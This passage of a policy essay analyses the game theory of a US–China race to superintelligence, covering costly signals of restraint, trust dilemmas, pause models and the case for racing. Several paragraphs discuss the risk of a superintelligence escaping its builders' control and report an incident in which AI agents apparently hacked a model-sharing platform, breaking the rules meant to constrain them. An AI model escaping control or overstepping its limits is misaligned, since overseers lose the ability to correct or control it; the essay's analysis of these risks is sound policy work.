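If *V*ᴅ is 100 and the penalty for breaking the promise is only 10, an aggressive state will make the promise. It avoids the war, waits for its DSA, breaks the promise and comes out 90 ahead. A restrained state would make the same promise, so the rival cannot use it to tell them apart. In the model, an aggressive state would refuse only if it were so worried about its rival catching up that it would rather fight early than restrict itself. Its refusal would then reveal its intentions.

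Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state pays and whether its later behaviour affects the bill.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | American voters may not object to breaking it, and other countries may be unable to punish a state with a DSA |
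| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems follow the pledge | An aggressive state would also pay, to avoid a war before it gained its DSA |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | Paying does not make trampling any less attractive |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover the money by behaving well | AI chips in a foreign country that could seize them | The chips may be worth less than the gains from trampling |

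Reducible costs, which a country can recover by keeping its promise, may be among the more promising signals that it won't attack. For example, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could destroy them if it saw the United States attack a rival. To avoid losing the chips, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough. A quantity that American politicians would accept today might be trivial to a country with superintelligence.

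The cost of a war works in much the same way as a penalty. If trampling the rival would cost the leader *C* in retaliation and lost trade, an aggressive leader holds back when

*m* + *C* ≥ *V*ᴅ.

With *V*ᴅ at 100 and *C* at 70, a penalty of 30 is enough. With an OSA, *C* is close to zero, so the penalty has to be close to 100. A leader that deliberately remains vulnerable, for instance by limiting its missile defences, may therefore be more convincing than one that makes promises. This has some precedent, since the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. But a leader can reverse such a choice, so the rival would have to keep watching.

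A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build only AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also have to check that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, and that each AI would pass the limits on to the next one it helped to build.

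Changes to American law would be easier to make but might not cover wars fought by AI. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are likely to last, more than a week. An AI-run first strike might not meet this definition, because it could take an hour and involve no soldiers.

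Restraint seems more achievable when the rival is unsure what will happen. If the rival would lose 100 by being trampled and 20 by fighting a preventive war, it should attack only if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. A rival that sees a 50 per cent chance of an American decisive strategic advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then trample it, puts its overall chance of being trampled at 25 per cent and attacks. If reassurance lowers the second estimate to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 15 per cent and the rival waits.

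This is why Patell and Guest think imperfect measures could still prevent a war. They think it is very difficult to make a credible promise of restraint when the rival is certain of both American dominance and American hostility, but more feasible when the rival is uncertain, which they consider realistic. The promise also only has to last until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

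### Loss of control and power at home

Seeking a DSA would harm the winner in some ways even if no rival reacted. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence imply that the race would be disastrous. People who favour racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

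If superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage, rivals will see the leader's project as a threat to their existence and may attack it. Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not detect the project or expected to win the race themselves. They argue that the leader has no need to race if rivals do not understand, that a project this large would be very hard to hide, and that if rivals expect to win, the race must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

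The reply about rivals that do not understand the coming advantage is the weakest, because a government might race to finish before they understand it. Secrecy is also risky. If the project's security is poor, spies can help rivals keep pace, and if it is good, rivals have more reason to attack.

The winner would risk losing control of its own AI however its rivals behaved. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A state would probably need extremely rapid progress to gain a decisive lead over other AI projects as well as over armies, and that pace would leave engineers little time to make each new system safe. The race would also discourage safety work, since every month spent on it would reduce the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials who feared defeat might accept a risk of losing control of more than 10 per cent. For comparison,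 the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the limit for the first atomic test at a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

This risk makes an OSA much harder to achieve. A superintelligence might be able to disarm every rival without losses but have a 5 per cent chance of escaping control. If victory has a value of 10 and loss of control has a value of −1,000, the expected loss from losing control is 50, five times the value of victory. The state might not even have a DSA, because losing control of its AI would probably mean failing to achieve its objectives.

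There is already some evidence of the danger. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack was far less serious than overthrowing a government, but it shows that a leading developer could not reliably control the agents it had.

Even an AI that obeyed orders could damage democracy in the country that won. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign states. A coup would be much easier with an army that did not depend on soldiers' consent. Damaging democracy at home would defeat the purpose of racing to protect it from China.

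### Would states hold back if they could trust each other?

Tan's model of the race, with its "suicide region", shows how two states can race even though both expect to be worse off for it. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think each state would prefer to hold back if the other did, a situation known as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

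Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these figures, even a rather unreliable inspection system could be good enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If it got 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to be above 50 per cent. If it got more than 10, it would race whatever the other did. People who favour racing think a careful leader could avoid war and keep control of its AI, so they would put a much higher value on racing alone. The disagreement is mainly about how large the dangers are, which game theory cannot determine.

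Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study how bad a loss of control would have to be for states to pause out of self-interest. They assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. In a simplified case, two equal states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning safely if both pause, and a safe win is worth 1. If one races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which would be *k* times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*k*, which is less than the 0.5 from pausing only if *k* is above about 2.3.

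Human extinction would surely be that bad, but a government will act on the risk only if it believes in it. In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. A state that is behind may also race while a more cautious leading state pauses. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing as experts and the public become more worried.

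### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that holding back may be dangerous too. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it compared only these risks, it would build. But if the race also brought a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war before the project was finished, the total risk of racing would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.90), or 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer.

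Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead would improve safety. A country comfortably ahead could use some of its lead to make its AI safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that an American moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced more than $53 billion of investment on the way to superintelligence. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the balance between states more stable.

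Rendall and colleagues question whether Aschenbrenner's plan would work. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. A decisive strategic advantage alone would not guarantee that losses stayed acceptable. The plan also works only if American leaders use their lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it cares whether superintelligence would be safe.

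They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from it. American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government's public behaviour is limited evidence of what it is doing in secret, and Alibaba's plans show that at least some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. But if China is not yet racing, an all-out American effort could prompt it to start.

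The "triple risk" in the paper's title is that a country could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. A lead reduces the first risk but may increase the other two. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend working on AI safety and sharing the results, even with China. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb would have threatened Americans too.

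AI safety research is harder to share without helping a rival, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. The leader might therefore give up part of its lead by sharing this research, but it would be less likely to suffer from an accident in a Chinese laboratory, which American military superiority might do nothing to prevent.
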